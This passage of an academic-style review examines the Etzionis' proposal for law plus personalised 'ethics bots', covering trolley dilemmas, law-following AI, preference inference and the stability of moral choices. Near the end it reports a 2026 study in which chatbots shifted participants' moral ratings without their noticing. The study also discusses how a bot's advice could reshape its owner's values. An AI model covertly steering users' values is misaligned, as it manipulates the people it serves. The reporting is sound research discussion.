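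The result depends on the assumption that a self-protective car shifts danger onto others and increases the total danger. It also doesn't cover pedestrians, who have no car to program. The case for protecting them rests on fairness, or on the fact that most owners sometimes walk. If buyers behaved as Bonnefon's participants predicted, a mandatory setting could keep people in human-driven cars, which are more dangerous.

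To settle the matter by law, legislators would also have to take a side in a philosophical dispute. Contissa and colleagues give the example of a car that will kill one pedestrian with 90 percent probability if it goes straight, or each of three passers-by with 60 percent probability if it swerves. A rule that minimizes expected deaths would send the car straight, since 0.9 is less than 1.8. A rule that the philosopher Derek Leben based on John Rawls's theory of justice would make it swerve, because that minimizes the risk to whoever is in the most danger.

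Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving, the subject of *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, settles part of the question. It requires cars to put human life first and forbids them to weigh lives by personal characteristics, but it does not state whether a car may kill one person to save several. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings. But even without such settings, a car's software determines whether it brakes, swerves or carries on, and therefore who is in danger.

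### The outlier fallacy

The Etzionis admitted that neither law nor ethics bots could cover extreme situations, but considered it a fallacy to base an account of machine ethics on them. Trolley cases are thought experiments that give the agent only two options, both of which harm someone, and no chance to look for a third. The Etzionis cited the legal adage that hard cases make bad law. A story about a ticking bomb, for example, may persuade people that torture is justified once, but it is a poor basis for a general policy. For the rare situations that remained, they proposed that the car choose at random whom to harm and that no-fault insurance, which pays without proof of blame, compensate the victims.

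Choosing at random between one life and another is reasonable, because both people get an equal chance of survival and nobody has ranked them. Contissa and colleagues also mention it as a way to break ties. Random choice is much harder to defend when the numbers differ. If a car must hit either one person or five, choosing at random kills three people on average, whereas always sparing the five kills one. An engineer who programs the car to choose at random has also made a moral decision on behalf of everyone involved. Insurance can support the bereaved, but it cannot make that decision fair.

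The Etzionis called these situations "once-in-a-million-miles" events, but they would add up across a large fleet, as crashes do. The Etzionis anticipated this objection and answered that many such events are unique, like the metallic balloon that once flew in front of a driverless car and confused it. But they also said that people should update the law or the bot when a situation recurs. Broad types of emergency, such as a child running into the road, would keep recurring, so the random choice would be at best a stopgap.

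In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) agrees that rarity is a poor reason to dismiss trolley cases, but offers a better one. A trolley case arises only if a car cannot avoid a collision but can still control whom it hits. At low speed it may have that control, but its passenger would probably survive hitting a wall, so the choice is not between two deaths. At a speed that would kill the passenger, the car may no longer have that control. Himmelreich presents this as a possibility that depends on engineering.

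In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), Keeling replies to Himmelreich and other critics, though not to the Etzionis. He argues that trolley cases would matter even if no car ever met one. A simplified case can isolate one morally relevant feature, just as the ideal gas law helps physicists understand real gases even though no real gas is ideal. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding toward a crowd. A car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing him. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to do this, but most people would surely think it permissible to brake instead. The case suggests that killing someone differs morally from letting people die, and engineers may need to account for that difference in ordinary designs.

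Keeling does not want cars to follow instructions derived from trolley cases, because in real driving it is seldom certain who will live or die. The Etzionis accepted that the cases help to teach ethics and start discussions. They and Keeling still disagree about who needs the principles. If the Etzionis are right, cars do not need them, but the legislators who write rules for cars still do.

Philosophers disagree about how much these legislators could learn from trolley cases. In *The Trolley Problem in the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo (2023) argues that two classic cases can inform judgments about some dilemmas involving driverless cars. In one, a bystander diverts a trolley from five people toward one. In the other, someone pushes a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Königs (2022) is more skeptical in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, which lists the Etzionis' paper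 among earlier discussions. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and condemn the push, but philosophers have struggled to find a principle that justifies the difference. Königs concludes that people should distrust their reactions to individual crash scenarios and rely on more general moral judgments.

Himmelreich proposes studying everyday traffic, such as crosswalks and left turns, where the same design decision affects enormous numbers of journeys. He calls extreme situations a distraction, much as the Etzionis did. But he adds in *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day* that the hard questions about ordinary driving concern everyone in a city, so the city or society has to agree on the answers. On this view, the owner should not decide how much margin the car gives a pedestrian.

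### Is existing law enough?

In *Issues in Science and Technology*'s *Eyes on AI* in 2017, Wendell Wallach, a scholar of technology and ethics, objected that laws, regulations and regulators were "sadly inadequate" for governing AI. He thought governance would rely increasingly on industry standards and engineering, backed by some means of enforcement. Wallach was answering the Etzionis' article on AI regulation, which dealt with human extinction, autonomous weapons and lost jobs, and he did not mention ethics bots. He also gave little support for his claim that the law was inadequate. Still, if he was right, the Etzionis' division between law and the owner's choice assigns lawmakers work they have not done. Traffic is a favorable example for the Etzionis because its rules are so detailed, whereas a robot that cares for an elderly patient has far fewer rules to follow.

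Even traffic law had gaps. In *Keeping AI Legal*, the Etzionis described a California policeman who stopped a Google car for driving too slowly and had no obvious person to cite. Ten years after that stop, in September 2025, police in San Bruno had the same problem when they stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn. A 2024 California law, effective July 2026, lets officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead. This follows the Etzionis' advice to treat the car as a tool and hold people responsible for it, but it required new legislation.

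Personal settings can also cover matters that the law has already settled. In October 2025, Tesla introduced a driving mode called "Mad Max," which makes its cars drive faster and change lanes more often than its other modes do. After drivers reported that cars in this mode exceeded speed limits, the US road safety regulator asked the company for information. A human must supervise Tesla's system and remains responsible. But the mode shows that a manufacturer can offer, as a personal preference, a choice that the Etzionis assigned to legislators.

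Some legal scholars now want developers to build obedience to law into AI systems in general. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should refuse to break a broad set of laws even when their users order them to. They worry about "AI henchmen," loyal to their users but unrestrained by law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, by Noam Kolt and colleagues (2026), also proposes using methods of legal interpretation to guide how AI systems reason. Such methods are necessary because much of the law is less precise than a speed limit. To follow a duty to take reasonable care, for example, a machine would have to judge what is reasonable, and for that it would need some of the moral understanding that the Etzionis hoped machines could do without.

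Developers have since added their own rules between the law and the user. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave, ranks the company's fundamental rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on the models, then instructions from users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar structure. It sets a few absolute prohibitions, lets businesses adjust Claude's other behavior within Anthropic's limits, and lets users adjust it within the limits those businesses allow.

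The Etzionis divide a machine's decisions between the law and the owner's choice, which leaves no place for rules set by companies. Such rules can close gaps faster than a legislature can, and they can protect third parties from a user's lawful but harmful wishes. But no legislature voted for them, and users can change only those that the companies let them change.

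## Can a machine learn a person's moral preferences from behaviour?

The Etzionis wanted the ethics bot to rely mainly on revealed preferences, inferred from what people do. They put less trust in stated preferences, which people report when asked, because people's descriptions of themselves may not match their behavior. Their example was a self-described churchgoer who played golf during services. They also cited research in which people's attitudes predicted their behavior poorly, and added that people have trouble putting their preferences into words.

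But behavior depends on more than values. A driver may own a Prius because her brother sold it to her cheaply, or never buy Styrofoam cups because no shop in her town stocks them. A man may buy shirts from a company without knowing that it mistreats its workers. The Etzionis expected privacy preferences to be fairly easy to infer, since people who care most about privacy use several email addresses and change their passwords often. Yet some people change their passwords only because their employers make them. The golfer may sincerely believe he should be in church. The bot has to determine whether he was following his values or failing to live up to them, but his records show only where he went.

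### Values and ways of choosing

Records of conduct cannot settle this question by themselves, however complete they are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this by treating behavior as the joint product of two unknowns. One is a reward function, R, which scores every action in every situation and so represents what the person values. The other is a planner, p, which turns those values into actions and contains all the person's good sense, biases and lapses. Together they produce a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in each situation:

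p(R) = π

Even an observer who knew a person's whole policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, could not work out their values from it alone. The policy depends on both the person's reward function, which represents their values, and their planner, which turns those values into actions, and the observer knows neither. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a possible planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is.

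When several explanations fit the same facts, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. They found that some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be.

| Explanation | What he values | How he chooses |
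|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Other things, but not charity | Acts sensibly on his values |
| Forgetful | Charity, among other things | Means to give, then forgets |
| Empty | Nothing | Follows a fixed routine |
| Perfect | Doing exactly what he does | Always takes the action he values most |
| Perverse | Not doing what he does | Always takes the action he values least |

The empty, perfect and perverse explanations are absurd but short, because a program that already contains the man's policy needs little extra code to generate them. A realistic explanation must also describe when and how he forgets. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer, although they do not prove it. They do prove that reversing both the values and the planner barely changes the length, at least in any programming language that can express the reversal briefly, so a preference for short explanations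 cannot distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

Most people would rule out the absurd explanations but might hesitate between indifference and forgetfulness. Suppose the man receives 20 appeals and responds to none, as we would expect if he doesn't care. If he cares but forgets half of all appeals, the chance that he would forget all 20 is about one in a million, so he almost certainly doesn't care. But if he forgets 99 percent of appeals, the chance is 82 percent, and the record is almost no evidence of his values. The conclusion depends on how forgetful he is, which we can't tell from his donations.

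The bot needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people tend to value and what counts as a mistake, to separate the two explanations. If it assumes a reminder restores his memory without changing his values, it can remind him and see whether he gives. If it assumes he reports his intentions honestly, it can ask him. If it assumes people forget all their commitments at about the same rate, it can check whether he also forgets birthdays and bills. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. A reminder might shame an indifferent man into giving, and he might claim to care to look good. People may also forget most often what matters least to them, in which case his forgetting is a sign that he doesn't care much.

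Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss ethics bots, and they do not consider the problem hopeless. People routinely judge one another's values and often agree, which suggests that they share assumptions of this kind. Engineers could build similar assumptions into a bot, but the user's profile would then depend partly on the engineers' opinion of which actions were mistakes. The Etzionis, however, wanted the bot to follow the user's values, not the programmer's.

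### How well can programs predict moral choices?

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study based on interviews with members of the public, points out that proposals to build people's moral preferences into AI usually assume those preferences are stable and well defined. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether they are stable by showing people pairs of fictional patients and asking which one should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many dependents they had. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers analyzed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

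In the second study, people gave their usual answer more than 99 percent of the time when the choice was easy, but only 86 to 88 percent of the time when it was controversial. Just five of the 52 never changed an answer to a repeated pair. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain the changes. They were least consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients had almost equal claims.

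These figures also show why predicting a group is different from predicting a person. For one controversial pair, 53 percent of all answers favored the same patient, so a program that always predicted the majority choice would have been right that often. A program that predicted each person's usual choice would have been right 86 percent of the time. No fixed prediction for each person could have done better, because the other 14 percent of answers went against that person's usual choice.

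Boerstler and colleagues also fitted statistical models to each participant's choices, with an average accuracy of 91 percent in the first study and 89 percent in the second. But when they fitted separate models to different sessions with the same person, the models agreed on about 80 percent of possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73 to 75 percent for models of different people. This comparison probably exaggerates people's inconsistency, because each single-session model had far less data than the models used to compare different people. Even when the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models of different sessions agreed only 88 to 89 percent of the time.

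*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, gave similar results. The 404 people it analyzed completed three to five sessions and changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the pair. Inconsistent people were also harder to predict. With one type of model, fitted separately to each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent. For the least consistent people, errors also tended to grow with time after training, so a bot would have to update their profiles more often.

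Updating is right only if the person's values have really changed. Some participants in this study came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. They may have grown tired, or worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but that it cannot tell from choices alone which has occurred. Their data contain a real example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

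Language models contain wide knowledge of moral opinion, but the published results for predicting individuals' decisions are weak. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers showed language models 20 decisions by each of 132 people and had them predict 20 more. The examples helped little or not at all, whereas a small neural network fitted to each person predicted 82 percent of the decisions correctly. Further training on many people's decisions worked better, raising the accuracy of four small open models from 54–58 percent to 69–77 percent, but a simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78 percent. When the trained models could decline to choose, they did so in the wrong cases and missed more than three quarters of those in which people were undecided. Stronger models may do better on all of these tasks.

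Language models are better at matching average preferences. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models come close to the averages in the Moral Machine experiment, which collected choices about driverless-car dilemmas from around the world. But the models' answers follow these preferences almost every time, even where people are divided. An ethics bot that relied on such a model could seem accurate overall while applying the majority's values to every owner.

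The programs in the kidney studies had an easier task than the Etzionis' bot would have. They predicted people's answers from their other answers to very similar questions, all about imaginary patients. An ethics bot would have to use people's shopping, driving and donations to predict different kinds of choices. An accuracy of 80 or 90 percent on kidney questions is therefore weak evidence of how well the bot would do.

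### Asking people instead

The questionnaire used in Exosoul, the Italian "exoskeleton" project, is meant to capture a person's "soft ethics," the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term for moral choices that go beyond what the law requires without breaking it. The Etzionis left roughly the same choices to the owner.

The questionnaire in *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* has 13 scenarios. In one, the machine that manages a post office's line breaks down, and the user must say whether she would stay and help the clerk. In another, she finds an open gate to a private park full of ripe fruit, with nobody around, and must say whether she would steal some. She then scores four considerations: the consequences for others, the consequences for herself, her own experience and respect for the law. The system would apply the resulting preference to every scenario that tests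 the same considerations. Like the Etzionis, the researchers assume that people bring the same values to different situations.

Before recording a preference, the system would check that a user's answer and scores are consistent. If the user would steal the fruit and gives the law a low score, the system would record a tendency to defy the law. If the user would steal the fruit but gives the law a high score, it would discard the answer as inconsistent. Yet that answer may be accurate, because a person can respect the law and sometimes give in to temptation. The researchers specified what this check should do but had not built it, and they did not test the method on users.

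Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, went further and built a working program. It handles cases where one person interrupts a robot that is serving another in a public place, such as a shopping mall. Each user has an ethical profile that ranks, from 1 to 5, how strongly certain people deserve to go first. In the paper's example, the robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks the way to the pharmacy.

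| Reason to go first | Applies to | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a small child | Alice | 4 | 5 |
| Has an urgent need | Alice | 3 | 3 |
| Is elderly | Bob | 2 | 4 |

Alice scores 7 points to Bob's 2 under her own rankings, and 8 to 4 under his. Both profiles favor Alice, so the robot keeps helping her. To reach this result, the program simulates a negotiation, considering one more reason in each round and stopping as soon as one user's profile favors the other user's request. If neither profile ever does, the program uses a rule such as first come, first served.

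Reichert and colleagues invented ten users and worked out by hand who should win in every pairing, with each user in both roles. The program gave the expected answer in all 90 cases and usually decided within two seconds. This shows that it follows its own rules, but no real person took part, so the test does not show that six or ten rankings can represent a real person's ethics. The researchers propose user studies as the next step. They also assume that users are honest, although a parent who wanted faster service could rank small children highest.

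### When the bot changes its user

In the experiment from *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, published in April 2026, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated eight mildly immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The scale ran from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to lower a rating above 5 or raise one below 5. In the other four, it discussed neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated the acts once more 14 to 16 days later.

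| Chatbot's aim | Participants | Rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A more lenient rating | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| A stricter rating | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| None (neutral topic) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The researchers report effect sizes as Cohen's d, which measures a change relative to the spread of the ratings. A d of 0.8 or more is conventionally considered large. For leniency, d was 0.83 just after the conversation and 1.05 two weeks later. For strictness, it was 1.58 at first, and the paper gives both 2.07 and 2.27 for the follow-up. The ratings did not change significantly over those two weeks, although the researchers say that the effects grew stronger. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which suggests that they did not notice its influence. The persuasive chatbot had a weaker and less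 consistent effect on how much punishment they thought the acts deserved.

Some of the movement could have happened without persuasion. Very high and very low ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people rate the same thing again, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. The neutral conversations only partly check for this, because the average rating before them was near the middle. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. However, their sample was small, and they measured opinions rather than conduct.

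An ethics bot's advice may change the preferences the bot is meant to learn. If it wrongly infers that its owner cares little about charity, its comments could lead her to see herself that way and give less. Her new records would then match the profile, and the bot's predictions would improve even though it never learned what she originally valued. Once a bot has begun to advise its owner, accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that it has learned her values correctly. Engineers could keep an old copy of each profile so that the owner could see what had changed, but she would still have to judge whether she had reconsidered her values herself or the bot had persuaded her to abandon them.

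### Are preferences the same as ethics?

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object to deriving a machine's ethics from what people prefer. Their objection would apply even if a bot could read its owner's preferences perfectly. They distinguish "values" in the sense of what people want, which researchers can discover by observation, from "values" in the sense of ethical principles that someone can defend with reasons. Preferences are facts about people, and facts alone do not show what anyone ought to do. For example, the premise that few people are honest does not imply that dishonesty is ethical.

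An engineer could fill the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values, whatever they are. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but they ask what justifies the premise. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), an earlier version of their argument, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker called such a premise unacceptable on its face, since most people cheat a little and whole societies have practiced slavery. Training the machine only on good behavior would not help, because the trainers would be relying on their own principles to decide what was good.

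Their alternative is to start with principles and use observation only to check the facts. For example, a principle of respect for autonomy might forbid a robot to move a patient against her will. That principle makes her preference matter, so the robot would need evidence of whether she objects.

Kim and colleagues do not discuss ethics bots in their argument, which is a general one. Judging from their proposal, the Etzionis would probably reply that the bot is meant only to follow its user's preferences. It records that she prefers clean fuel, but does not judge whether clean fuel is morally better. Kim and colleagues allow for something similar when they say that summarizing preferences is not fallacious as long as nobody draws moral conclusions from the summary.

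But the bot also instructs the car to buy the fuel, and to justify that, the Etzionis need the premise that owners are entitled to decide such matters within the law. This moral principle about autonomy is plausible for fuel, but less plausible when the owner's choice puts other people at risk. The premise lets the Etzionis avoid the fallacy, but they have to defend it as Kim and colleagues would require.

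The reply also assumes that the bot can tell what it means to follow its user. Kim and colleagues describe research on "bounded ethicality," in which people act against their own moral beliefs without noticing, often because of unconscious prejudice. A man might believe in helping everyone equally but nearly always stop for hitchhikers of his own race. A bot that learned from his record would tell his driverless car to do the same, and he might be appalled to find out.
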